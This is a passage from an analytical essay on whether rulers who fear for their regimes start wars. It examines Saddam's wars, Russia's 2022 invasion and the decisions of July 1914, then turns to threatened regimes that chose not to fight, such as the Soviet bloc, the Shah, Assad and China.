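Saddam also described something close to a commitment problem. He said that nobody obeyed Khomeini's orders and that the president and parliament had no more control than Khomeini did. In his view, so many people shared power that Iran was more likely to agree on war than on peace. If he was right, no Iranian leader could have made a reliable promise to leave Iraq alone.

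Iraq had largely the same leadership in 1975, when Iran was also using Iraq's own population against the government. That time, the regime responded by giving up half of the Shatt al-Arab river. Saddam explained at the meeting that the army had nearly run out of artillery shells and had only three heavy bombs left. The Shah could also deliver what he promised, and the Kurdish revolt collapsed within weeks. A foreign danger to the regime therefore produced a concession when Iraq was weak and the other side could keep a bargain, but accompanied an attack when Iraq felt strong and had nobody reliable to bargain with.

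Iraq seems to have had enough reason to fight for the river even without Saddam's fear for his regime. That fear better explains why he was willing to risk a general war for it, though he also underestimated the risk. He told the meeting that he didn't want a general war, and that Iraq would force Iran's head into the mud until it accepted the new border. Instead the war lasted eight years. Iraq's Shi'i soldiers mostly fought for their government, so the danger of rebellion may have been smaller than Saddam feared. But by 1982 Iranian troops were crossing into Iraq, and Iran had made his removal a condition of peace.

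### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990

Ten years later, Saddam thought the danger came from the United States and Israel. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), which draws on Iraqi archives, traces his thinking from late 1989. He expected the Soviet Union's decline to leave the United States without a rival for about five years, until Japan and Europe restored a balance. He thought the Americans and Israelis would try to destabilise his government in the meantime. From December, he received intelligence warnings of a surprise Israeli attack like the one that destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

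Kuwait was producing more oil than its quota allowed, which cost Iraq money. On this account, Saddam had concluded by the summer that the Kuwaiti royal family was helping an American plot to ruin Iraq before Israel struck. He told a visitor that autumn, "The battle is broader than Kuwait."

If Saddam believed his own forecast, he had an unusual reason for a preventive war. A country that expects its position to improve in five years should normally keep quiet and wait. Attacking makes sense only if its ruler doubts he will last that long or thinks the attack will break up the plot. Fear for the regime therefore explains more of this decision than of the decision to attack in 1980.

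The usual, simpler explanation is that Iraq invaded Kuwait for economic gain. Iraq had come out of the war with Iran owing about $80 billion, with a huge idle army and a rich, nearly defenceless neighbour. Seizing Kuwait would cancel some of the debt and bring in a great deal of oil. Gause treats this as the main alternative to his own account, usually combined with the idea that dictators are aggressive by nature. Kuwait was just as defenceless in 1989, but early that year, Gause notes, Iraq was founding a cooperation council with three Arab states and signing a non-aggression pact with Saudi Arabia. According to Sa'd al-Bazzaz, an Iraqi newspaper editor, the meetings that planned the invasion began only in mid-June 1990.

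But the price of oil fell steeply in the first half of 1990, so the timing is consistent with a need for money as well as fear of a plot. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a dictator who can't pay his soldiers or feed his cities has reason to fear for his regime, whoever caused the price to fall.

In July Kuwait agreed to respect its oil quota, but it could have started overproducing again as soon as Iraqi troops left the border. Anyone who thought the overproduction was part of an American conspiracy would have found the promise worthless.

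Saddam doesn't seem to have thought his odds were poor. He expected some American military response but believed he could outlast it, and told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He planned almost alone. Party leaders learned only four hours before the invasion that the army would take all of Kuwait instead of a small part. When Aziz asked why, Saddam replied that it made no difference. According to the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, he insisted on receiving intelligence without analysis and often badly misread American and Iranian policy as a result. The plot he feared was probably one of those misreadings, since the Bush administration had spent 1989 trying to improve relations with him, and his belief that he could survive an American attack may well have been another.

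Concern for the regime is easier to see in Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait than in his decision to invade. He was convinced that if he withdrew peacefully he would lose the respect of Iraqis, including the elites who kept him in power. The Argentine junta was in a similar position in the Falklands once crowds had come out to celebrate. Debt and greed could have been enough to cause the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam's fear of a plot mainly helps explain why he thought he had to act that summer.

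### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Scholars have no captured minutes of Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022, and they disagree about President Vladimir Putin's motives. Robert Person and Michael McFaul argued in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022) that he saw a democratic Ukraine as a threat to his own rule. Ukrainians are close to Russians in language and history, and crowds in Kyiv had overturned a rigged election in 2004 and driven out a president in 2014. If Ukrainians prospered, Russians might ask why they couldn't do the same. Ukraine could not have bargained this danger away, because a promise of neutrality would have left its elections in place.

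This would be a real foreign danger to the regime, but hardly a pressing one. By early 2022 Putin had jailed Alexei Navalny, the best-known opposition leader, and banned his organisation. The independent Levada Center put Putin's approval at about 70 per cent. A constitutional change in 2020 allowed him to stay in office until 2036. Ukraine was also poorer than Russia and had serious corruption, so its example may not have tempted many Russians yet. A threat doesn't have to be immediate to motivate a preventive war, but there must be some reason to expect that it will soon be harder to stop.

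The political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued since 2014 that the West provoked Russia by trying to draw Ukraine into its alliances. On this view, Putin was waging an ordinary preventive war to protect the state, and a Russian leader with no worries about his own position could have reasoned the same way. NATO had declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member, Western countries were training and arming Ukrainian soldiers, and in December 2021 Moscow demanded a treaty ruling out further enlargement. However, Ukraine had no date for joining, and several NATO members were in no hurry to admit it. When Finland joined in 2023, more than doubling Russia's land border with NATO, Russia had already moved many of its troops away from the Finnish frontier to fight in Ukraine.

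Other scholars think Putin wanted the land and the people. In July 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back what was Russia's, and that September he annexed four Ukrainian provinces. He could have said these things to justify a war he wanted for other reasons, but the essay came seven months before the invasion, and the annexations were hard to reverse. Both fit an imperial motive better than a wish for a neutral buffer.

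Overconfidence can explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine without any fear for the regime. The invasion plan assumed that Kyiv would fall within days, so Putin was probably more like a secure leader who attacks because he overestimates his chances than a desperate one who knows they are poor. If he did mean to protect his rule, the war also created a new danger to it. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries had been fighting in Ukraine, sent them towards Moscow.

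## Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia in July 1914

Historians have minutes from July 1914, when Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia grew into the First World War. The emperors of Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia all had serious trouble at home, and all three went to war even though somebody close to power in each country had warned that a great war could bring down the monarchy.

### How Austria-Hungary decided

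On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Princip and his friends wanted Bosnia to leave the empire and form a state with the other South Slavs, mainly Serbs and Croats. Serbian officers had helped arm them.

The government in Vienna had worried about Serbia for years, but it was not planning a war that summer. Four days before the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, a foreign ministry official, Franz von Matscheko, drafted a memorandum for the foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold. It recommended diplomacy, in particular an alliance with Bulgaria. After the murder, Berchtold's staff made its language harsher, and Count Alexander Hoyos took it to Berlin.

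Kaiser William II promised Austria-Hungary support on 5 July, and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed it the next day. Jarausch (2012, first published in 1969) quotes the Austrian ambassador's report in *The Illusion of Limited War*. According to the report, the chancellor said that Austria-Hungary would have to judge for itself what to do about Serbia, and that it could count on Germany "whatever its decision". The ambassador added that Bethmann Hollweg seemed to think immediate action was the best solution.

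Berchtold opened a council of ministers with this news on 7 July. According to the official minutes, *Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, he accepted that fighting Serbia might mean fighting Russia. But he expected the empire's position to get steadily worse, because Russia was trying to unite the Balkan states against it. He also thought the empire's own South Slavs and Romanians would take inaction for weakness. He wanted to strike first, while the empire could still stop the process.

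The Austrian prime minister, Karl von Stürgkh, thought the monarchy's existence was at stake and said he would consider its South Slav provinces lost if nothing happened. He also worried that Germany might not repeat its offer. Leon Biliński, the finance minister, who was also responsible for Bosnia, reported that people there were saying King Peter of Serbia would come and free them. The war minister, Alexander von Krobatin, complained that the government had already missed two chances to deal with Serbia, and he expected the balance of forces to shift heavily against Austria-Hungary later.

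Only István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, argued against a war. He wanted to make hard demands that Serbia could meet, and to fight only if it refused. He thought better administration would calm Bosnia, where the police had let six or seven men already known to them line the archduke's route with bombs and revolvers. Waiting might also help, since Russia could get into difficulties in Asia, or Bulgaria could recover from its recent defeat and attack Serbia.

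Berchtold answered that Austria-Hungary had already tried humiliating Serbia. Serbia had backed down several times since 1908, most recently the previous autumn, and relations were as tense as ever. The Bavarian envoy in Vienna heard a similar argument from a confidential source, that a settlement on paper would deepen Serbia's hatred without guaranteeing that Serbia kept its promises. Dirr (1925) printed the envoy's report of 10 July in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*. This commitment problem was fairly real. The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, had little control over the officers who had helped Princip, so even a sincere promise from him might have been worth little.

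Everyone except Tisza concluded that the demands should be so severe that Serbia would reject them.

General Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, joined the meeting in the afternoon. He had proposed war with Serbia about twenty-five times in 1913 alone. He asked the secretary to leave his answers about fighting Russia out of the minutes, so they lack the part that would best show what odds the ministers thought they faced. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* quotes Conrad as saying months later that he had been fully aware of the difficulties but as a soldier "could not advise against going to war". On the day of the murder, he had written to Gina von Reininghaus, the woman he hoped to marry, that the struggle would be hopeless, but that such an old monarchy and such a glorious army could not go under without glory.

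Tisza gave way within a week. Samuel Williamson, in *Austria-Hungary and the Origins of the First World War* (1991), attributes this partly to German pressure and to Tisza's fears for Transylvania, a part of Hungary with a large Romanian population. Tisza had first thought that a war would tempt Romania to attack there, but he came to think that inaction would encourage the Romanians more. According to the minutes of the next council, *Protokoll des zu Wien am 19. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, Conrad assured him that the troops staying behind in Transylvania could put down a local revolt. These troops, few of whom were Romanian, could delay a Romanian army but not stop it.

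Tisza also made the others declare unanimously that the monarchy was not fighting for conquest. The declaration still allowed them to "correct" the border and hand Serbian land to other countries. Stürgkh hoped to depose the Serbian dynasty as well.

The ministers delayed the ultimatum until 23 July, so that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, would be leaving St Petersburg when the news arrived, and they gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Pašić was away campaigning for an election. The Serbian minister who received the ultimatum immediately told a Russian diplomat that no Serbian government could accept it, according to a telegram in Пројекат Растко (Project Rastko), a Serbian digital library. Serbia accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder inquiry on its soil. William II thought this reply removed every reason for war, but Austria-Hungary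 declared war on 28 July.

### What the ministers were afraid of losing

Nobody at either council spoke of losing his position except Tisza, who hinted on 7 July that he would resign if the others ignored him. Their silence is weak evidence, but their circumstances also suggest that fear for their jobs was not the motive. They held office at the emperor's discretion, and Stürgkh had suspended the Austrian parliament in March. No party or group of officers was close to deposing Franz Joseph, who had reigned since 1848. Conrad had lost his post in 1911 after pressing too hard for a war against Italy, so he knew that calling for war could damage his career.

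Berchtold is the most doubtful case. Critics had called him weak during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and he may have wanted to prove them wrong. But he was one of the richest noblemen in the empire, so dismissal would not have ruined him. When he lost office in January 1915, he retired to his estates.

The theory of diversionary war also fits this case badly. The Bavarian envoy reported on 14 July that only a few people knew what was coming and that the public had no idea how serious the situation was. As with the Falklands, secrecy had other purposes, so it is weaker evidence against diversion than it seems. But the subjects who most worried the Austro-Hungarian government were its own South Slavs, and a war against Serbia was unlikely to win their support.

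The ministers talked mostly about losing territory: first Bosnia, then the other South Slav lands and perhaps Transylvania. The *Austro-Hungarian Red Book*, which the government published during the war to justify itself, accuses Serbia of working for the "forcible separation" of these lands. The accusation could be propaganda, but the ministers had expressed the same fear in secret. Their reasoning therefore fits preventive war best.

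The ruling groups' concern for their own power still mattered. The empire might have tried to satisfy its South Slavs by giving them a state within the empire, equal in status to Austria and Hungary, but that would have taken much of the Hungarian elite's power. Miklós Komjáthy, who edited the minutes of 19 July, explains that Tisza opposed annexing Serbian land partly because more Slavs would threaten Hungarian dominance. Tisza didn't tell the council this, and he set it out in detail only in October 1915. According to Komjáthy, the same concern remained one of the greatest obstacles to even superficial reform until the empire's last days. Fear for the regime therefore helped to block one peaceful response to South Slav discontent, and the ministers' silence about that fear in July 1914 doesn't prove it was absent.

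Conrad's letter comes closest to describing a gamble for resurrection, though on behalf of an empire and an army rather than a ruler. The threshold formula shows how much such a gamble depends on pessimism about peace. Suppose the empire had a 90 per cent chance of surviving after a victory and 5 per cent after a defeat. If its chance of surviving in peacetime was only 10 per cent, war improved its odds of survival as long as the chance of victory was above about 6 per cent. If its peacetime chance was 70 per cent, the chance of victory had to be above 76 per cent.

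Recent historians mostly think Austria-Hungary's chances of surviving in peacetime were much better than Conrad believed. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark takes the Serbian threat seriously but also describes a growing economy and an administration that most subjects valued. Pieter Judson argues in *The Habsburg Empire* (2016) that nationalist politicians usually competed for influence inside the empire and gave little thought to leaving it. When the army mobilised, South Slav soldiers reported for duty and fought, many of them against Serbia. The fear that led to the war was sincere but probably exaggerated.

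### Whether Germany's rulers wanted a war against socialism

Without Germany's promise, Austria-Hungary would probably not have dared to attack. A well-known argument is that Germany's rulers made the promise because of their enemies at home. The German historian Fritz Fischer caused an uproar in 1961 by arguing that Germany had deliberately risked a great war to become a world power. Hans-Ulrich Wehler, Volker Berghahn and others put more weight on the landowning elite's fear of democracy. In 1983 David Kaiser, in *Germany and the Origins of the First World War*, described a far-reaching consensus among historians that the government had used an aggressive foreign policy against socialism since 1897, and had helped to start a war in 1914 because it saw no other way out of its difficulties at home. Arno Mayer thought some members of the government wanted a triumph abroad to save the monarchy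 and Prussia's three-class franchise, which gave the rich far more weight in elections than the poor.

This would be a diversionary war in response to a threat to the regime's survival, and Germany's rulers did have grounds for worry. The Social Democrats had been the largest party in parliament since 1912. 1914-1918-Online's *Bethmann Hollweg, Theobald von* describes how the chancellor tried to keep them from open hostility but could not reform the franchise. But the danger wasn't pressing. In December 1913 parliament censured Bethmann Hollweg by 293 votes to 54 over the army's unlawful arrests of civilians in the Alsatian town of Zabern, and he stayed in office because only the Kaiser could dismiss him.

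The argument also requires that the decision-makers believed a war would help them at home. Bethmann Hollweg believed the opposite. On 4 June 1914 he told the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, Count Lerchenfeld, that some people expected a war to strengthen conservatism in Germany. He thought it would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats, who preached peace. He rejected a preventive strike because, in Jarausch's translation, it "would topple several thrones". When he heard in early July that the Conservative leader, Ernst von Heydebrand, expected war to restore the patriarchal order, he called this nonsense.

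That last remark comes from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. Historians have argued for decades over whether Riezler rewrote his July 1914 entries after the war, so the diary is weak evidence by itself. Lerchenfeld wrote his report more than three weeks before the assassination in Sarajevo, when nobody had a decision to defend, so it doesn't have this problem.

Years earlier, William II had similarly treated fear of revolution as a reason to stay at peace. During the first Moroccan crisis, he wrote to his chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that the socialists had to be crushed, in a bloodbath if necessary, before Germany could fight a foreign war.

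Bethmann Hollweg's dealings with the Social Democrats in July 1914 also give no sign that he wanted war as a way to weaken them or gain the workers' cooperation. His government halted plans to arrest people it considered enemies of the state. He held secret talks with Albert Südekum, a moderate Social Democrat, who promised that the party was planning no strikes or sabotage. Some generals wanted to use the crisis to teach the "Reds" a lesson, but Bethmann Hollweg stopped them. He needed the workers' cooperation to fight Russia.

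Dale Copeland, whose theory of declining great powers relies heavily on this case, explains the war by Russia's growth. There is much better evidence for this explanation. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by around 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. The German general staff had just sent the foreign ministry two studies of these developments. That spring the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance. According to Riezler's diary entry for 8 July, the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, said that the future belonged to Russia, which was growing into a nightmare. In February 1918 Bethmann Hollweg admitted to a liberal politician that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", and recalled the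 generals' claim that Germany could still fight without losing in 1914 but not two years later.

Copeland goes further and argues that Bethmann Hollweg wanted a war with Russia and manoeuvred to bring it about. The telegrams only partly support this. On 28 July Bethmann Hollweg told his ambassador in Vienna that Russia must bear the blame for any wider war. But he needed this whether he wanted the war or merely expected it, because the Social Democrats would not otherwise support him. Over the next two days he pressed Berchtold to stop at Belgrade and accept British mediation, and Berchtold refused.

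Jarausch's reading seems closer to the evidence. He describes a calculated risk with three possible results. Bethmann Hollweg preferred a short war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which might split Russia from France and Britain. A war against Russia and France was less welcome, though the generals promised a good chance of winning it. Only a war that included Britain seemed unacceptable. Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) is also sceptical that the war was deliberately planned. According to Military History's *Book of the month July Crisis*, Otte finds that none of the leading figures in any country wanted a European war, and that a long peace had made them less aware of what one would involve.

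Domestic politics may still have mattered indirectly. Niall Ferguson argued in *Public Finance and National Security* (1994) that Germany could have afforded a much bigger army, but that its federal constitution and resistance to new taxes kept the government from raising the money. In 1913 the war minister, Josias von Heeringen, also resisted a larger expansion, partly because he would have had to recruit officers from classes he distrusted. If Ferguson is right, the elite's wish to protect its position made Germany weaker than it had to be, and so made Russia's growth more frightening, but this doesn't show that the elite started a war to defeat socialism.

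In July 1914 neither Bethmann Hollweg nor the monarchy was about to fall, and he thought the war itself was the greater danger to the throne, so he wasn't gambling for resurrection. Goemans does find that reasoning in Germany's later war aims, but by then the government had already asked its people for enormous sacrifices.

### Russia's two dangers

Pyotr Durnovo, a Russian reactionary who had helped crush the revolution of 1905 as interior minister, gave the clearest warning in a February 1914 memorandum to Tsar Nicholas II against fighting Germany. According to the editor's comments in *Peter Durnovo memorandum to Emperor Nicholas II of Russia* (1914), the predictions are accurate enough to make a sceptic wonder when Durnovo really wrote them, but the émigré writer Mark Aldanov examined the question and judged the text authentic.

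Durnovo thought Russia and Germany had no vital interests in conflict, so even a victory would bring Russia little except debts to its allies. A war would also be very hard to win. Britain could send few troops and France would stay on the defensive, so Russia would have to do most of the fighting. Russia was short of heavy guns, machine guns and railways, and could not make enough munitions to replace what it used.

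He then described how a defeat would become a revolution. The public would blame the government for every setback, and the Duma, Russia's parliament, would begin a bitter campaign against it. Agitators would promise land to the peasants and factories to the workers. The army, having lost its most reliable men, would be too demoralised to restore order. Nobody would obey the liberal politicians who had started the campaign either, and Russia would fall into "hopeless anarchy". He expected a defeated Germany to suffer a similar upheaval.

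Five months later, on 24 July, the tsar's ministers met to decide whether to support Serbia. Tens of thousands of workers had been on strike in St Petersburg, and some had built barricades. The finance minister, Peter Bark, described the discussion in his memoirs. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, argued that Germany had treated Russia's earlier concessions as weakness, and that abandoning Serbia would finish Russia as a power in the Balkans. The most influential speech came from the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein. He knew that war could be dangerous, because the defeat by Japan had led to the revolution of 1905. But he thought the Duma and the public would not understand a government that failed to act boldly when vital interests were at stake, and he had come to believe that firmness was more likely than concession to prevent war.

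Durnovo and Krivoshein both thought the monarchy was weak, but they reached opposite conclusions because they feared different people. Krivoshein worried about educated opinion. Durnovo thought the government could safely offend the liberal opposition, which represented almost nobody, while the peasants and workers, who could bring down the state, had no interest in Serbia. If Durnovo was right, another retreat would have brought the tsar some furious speeches and newspaper articles, while a war could have ended his rule.

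Krivoshein's argument resembles the one Debs and Goemans make about dictators, who may refuse a concession because it would endanger their rule. But conceding would also have harmed Russia itself. In his public statement of 2 August, Sazonov (1914), in *The July Crisis*, objected to Serbia's humiliation and to Austria-Hungary's plan to dominate the Balkans. A public statement would probably omit the tsar's domestic worries, but Sazonov had also put the foreign reasons first in private. A secure Russian government could well have made the same choice. Fear of discredit at home probably made it easier for the ministers to agree.

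The Russian ministers' first steps were fairly cautious. According to Bark, they expected firmness to deter Austria-Hungary, and they asked for more time for Serbia to reply. The *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914) shows that they also approved in principle the mobilisation of four military districts and told the finance minister to reduce the government's deposits in Germany and Austria. Nicholas hesitated much longer. He ordered a general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from William II, then yielded to Sazonov and reinstated it the next afternoon.

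There is no good evidence that anyone who took part in the decision wanted a war to distract the strikers. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who needed interior minister Nikolai Maklakov's signature on the mobilisation order, later described finding him in a room full of icons. Maklakov said that the masses were fonder of revolution than of victory over Germany, but that nobody could escape his fate, and then he crossed himself and signed.

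### Why the earlier crises ended peacefully

If trouble at home made these governments go to war in 1914, it is strange that they hadn't done so earlier. In *First World War*, Mulligan asks a similar question about militarism, namely why such a heavily armed continent had stayed at peace for so long. Europe had already been through similar crises. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia nearly led to war in 1908–09, France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco in 1911, and during the Balkan Wars Austria-Hungary threatened force three times to keep Serbia or its ally Montenegro out of Albania. By then Germany's Social Democrats were strong, South Slav nationalism was spreading, and Russia had had one revolution.

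In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Jack Levy and William Mulligan argue that slowly changing conditions, including social ones, can't explain why the July 1914 crisis led to a general war when earlier crises hadn't. Part of their answer is the shift of power in the Balkans, where Serbia had almost doubled its territory by 1913 and Romania was drifting away from its alliance with Austria-Hungary. They also stress the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which provided a pretext for war and removed its most effective opponent in Vienna.

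Franz Ferdinand disliked Serbs and was no pacifist, but he had repeatedly helped to stop Conrad from going to war. In February 1913 he warned Berchtold that a war with Russia would bring down the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or perhaps both. He was due to inherit the throne, and his fear for the dynasty made him careful. Levy and Mulligan think that a similar crisis would probably have ended differently had he been alive. This is hard to test because his death also made Germany and the ministers in Vienna much more willing to act.

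Bethmann Hollweg had urged restraint on Austria-Hungary during the Balkan Wars, but by July 1914 he feared losing Germany's last important ally if he did so again. In *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), an exchange among four historians, John Röhl points to a meeting in December 1912 at which William II discussed war with his military chiefs. Röhl believes that they decided to postpone it. Moltke wanted to fight soon, but Admiral Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months to prepare the navy. Many historians doubt that the meeting decided anything. If Röhl is right, they waited because the navy was not ready, and the Social Democrats' great election victory eleven months earlier had not been enough to make them start a war.

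This comparison is strong evidence against domestic danger as the trigger, but weaker evidence against its having any influence. If trouble at home had raised the chance of war in each crisis from 10 to 20 per cent, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that all five earlier crises ended peacefully. Domestic danger had also grown in some places, especially Russia, where strikes had increased sharply since 1912.

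### What became of the dynasties

All three dynasties lost their thrones. Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917 after soldiers in the capital joined a revolt over bread and the war, and the Bolsheviks shot him and his family in July 1918. The revolution closely followed Durnovo's outline, including the helplessness of the liberals who took power first. William II fled to the Netherlands in November 1918, when sailors and workers rose against a government that had just asked for an armistice, and he lived there comfortably until 1941. The Social Democrats took over in Germany, as Bethmann Hollweg had feared.

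Franz Joseph was still emperor when he died in 1916. His successor, Charles, gave up power in November 1918, tried twice to recover the Hungarian throne, and died in exile on Madeira in 1922. A socialist shot Stürgkh in a Vienna restaurant in 1916, and soldiers killed Tisza at his home in Budapest as the empire fell apart. Romania took Transylvania. Bosnia and the other South Slav provinces joined Serbia in a new kingdom under King Peter, whom the Bosnians in Biliński's report had been expecting.

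## Threatened regimes that did not go to war

The emperors of 1914 are famous partly because they went to war. Rulers who face a revolution and do not go to war seldom appear in books about why wars start. *Selection Bias in Qualitative Research* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) gives the onset of war as an example of an outcome that draws researchers to the cases where it happened.

Suppose 1,000 rulers each have an enemy within reach, and 200 of them are in danger of overthrow. If six of those 200 start a war, and four of the other 800 do, the threatened rulers are six times as likely as the rest to start one. But 194 of the 200 stay at peace. A history of the ten wars would leave them out, and anyone who predicted war whenever a regime was in danger would be wrong 97 per cent of the time.

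Chiozza and Goemans also found that even leaders with a 3 in 10 risk of violent overthrow usually went a year without starting a crisis. A few peaceful cases can't improve on their estimates, but they can show what threatened rulers did instead of going to war and why war didn't appeal to them.

### The Soviet bloc, 1989–91

The communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power one after another in 1989, and none of them attacked a neighbour. Mark Kramer argues in *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that popular opposition was no deeper that year than in earlier crises, such as the Hungarian rebellion of 1956 or the rise of Poland's Solidarity trade union in 1980–81. The difference was Soviet policy. Until then, a communist government in trouble could expect Soviet tanks to save it, so it had no need to start a desperate war. But in December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that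 he would withdraw 50,000 troops from the region, and he made it increasingly clear that the rest would stay in their barracks.

Without that protection, most of the governments gave way. Poland's General Wojciech Jaruzelski negotiated with Solidarity and allowed a partly free election in June 1989, and Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In Leipzig, East Germany, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October, and the security forces let them pass. Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him as party leader nine days later. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania chose repression, and his forces fired on crowds in Timișoara in December. Within a week the army had changed sides, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day.

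Ceaușescu had also looked abroad for a solution. In August he urged the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to act together to keep Solidarity out of government in Poland. He had reason to fear the example Solidarity would set, but Moscow refused, and Romania could not easily have intervened alone because it doesn't border Poland. The other governments' only foreign enemy was NATO, and attacking it would have risked nuclear war. Their conscripts also came from the same families as the protesters.

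In 1989, Gorbachev could have sent troops into Eastern Europe, as his predecessors did in 1956 and 1968. That would have wrecked his arms agreements with the West, cut off loans the Soviet economy needed and strengthened the party conservatives who opposed his reforms. He also seems to have misjudged the danger, because he expected reformed socialist governments to survive. He is therefore a poor example of a leader who chose peace while expecting his own regime to fall.

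The year 1991 is a better test, because by then the Soviet Union was plainly breaking up. Soviet forces killed 14 people in Vilnius that January while trying to stop Lithuania from leaving. In August a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They gave up after three days, when some of their officers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Both operations took place inside the Soviet Union. The danger came from Lithuanians, Ukrainians and Russians who no longer wanted to belong to it, and defeating a foreign country would not have changed their minds.

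The Soviet collapse fits poorly with Copeland's theory that great powers become dangerous when they expect a steep decline. Nuclear weapons may explain the exception, since in Powell's model a sufficiently destructive war is never worth starting to prevent a decline. They also made an invasion of the Soviet Union almost unthinkable, so its leaders could lose their empire without fearing for Russia's safety.

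Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991 and lived freely for another thirty years. Egon Krenz, Honecker's successor, later served less than four years in prison for his part in the shootings at the Berlin Wall, and Jaruzelski died before any court convicted him. The leaders could not have known that they would face so little punishment, but those who negotiated had at least some chance to influence what happened to them.

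### The Shah and Assad

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had a military of roughly 400,000 men when protests spread across his country in 1978. He alternated between force and concessions. Troops killed dozens of demonstrators in Tehran on 8 September, a day Iranians call Black Friday. In November he appointed a military government, but said on television the same day that he had heard the voice of the revolution. He then had his former prime minister arrested. Strikers cut off most of the country's oil exports.

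Iraq was the obvious foreign enemy, but the Shah had settled with it in 1975, and he now used that settlement against his opponents. Ayatollah Khomeini was living in the Iraqi city of Najaf, and at Iran's request the Iraqi government pressured him until he left in October 1978. This backfired badly because Khomeini moved to a village near Paris, where he could telephone his followers in Tehran and talk to the world's press.

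A war with Iraq would have taken the Shah's soldiers away from cities they could barely control, and winning it would not have stopped the strikes. Many of the soldiers were conscripts who respected the clergy, and growing numbers were deserting. The Shah was also secretly ill with cancer, which gave him a private reason to give up. In exile he wrote that a king could not save his throne by shedding his people's blood, though this may have been partly an excuse for losing it. He left Iran on 16 January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral less than four weeks later.

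The Shah's exile shows how unreliable a safe exit can be. He moved through several countries before the United States admitted him for medical treatment in October 1979. Partly in response, Iranian protesters seized the American embassy and held its diplomats for 444 days, according to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026). Governments that remember this may hesitate to shelter another fallen ruler, and a ruler under threat may know that he can't count on exile.

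Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, relied on foreign protection for much longer. After an uprising in 2011 turned into a civil war, Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah sent him fighters, and Russia's air force joined in 2015. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine and, as War on the Rocks notes, Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. Rebels took Aleppo at the end of November. On 4 December Assad announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but his army was already dissolving. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

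Bashar al-Assad had two hostile neighbours and a serious grievance against each. Israel had held the Golan Heights since 1967, and Turkey had troops in northern Syria and supported some of the rebels. But both were much stronger than Syria, and a war with either, won or lost, was unlikely to disarm the rebels in Idlib. Assad kept the Golan front fairly quiet even while Israel was bombing targets inside Syria. He may have tried a small diversion early in the uprising, but he did not attempt a larger one. In May and June 2011, Palestinian demonstrators reached the Golan ceasefire line through an area that Syrian forces normally kept closed, and Israeli soldiers shot some of them. Many Syrians suspected that the government had let the demonstrators through to draw attention away from the uprising.

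Protection from abroad also seems to have made Assad less willing to compromise. Turkey's President Erdoğan offered several times in 2024 to meet him, but Assad wanted Turkish troops to leave Syria first. He apparently thought Russian air support made it safe to wait.

### China's concessions to its neighbours

China offers the best evidence that danger at home can make a regime more accommodating abroad. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. China offered a substantial compromise in 17 of them, and 15 of those ended in a final settlement. It usually received less than half of the disputed land.

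Fravel argues that doing nothing is usually a government's safest policy in a territorial dispute, because fighting is risky and giving up land is unpopular. But the dispute also keeps the neighbours from helping each other. The lost help matters little in quiet times and a great deal during a revolt near the border, when a neighbour can shelter the rebels or hand them over. A threatened government may then trade land for help, which Fravel calls a "diversionary peace".

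| Trouble at home | Neighbours to which China offered compromises | What China received |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma, Nepal, India | 18% of the land disputed with Burma and 6% with Nepal; no agreement with India |
| Famine after the Great Leap Forward, and unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Soviet Union | From none (Afghanistan) to 60% (Pakistan); the Soviet talks failed |
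| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam | About half in each case |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | About 22% and 32% from the first two; 4% of the Pamir mountains claimed from Tajikistan |

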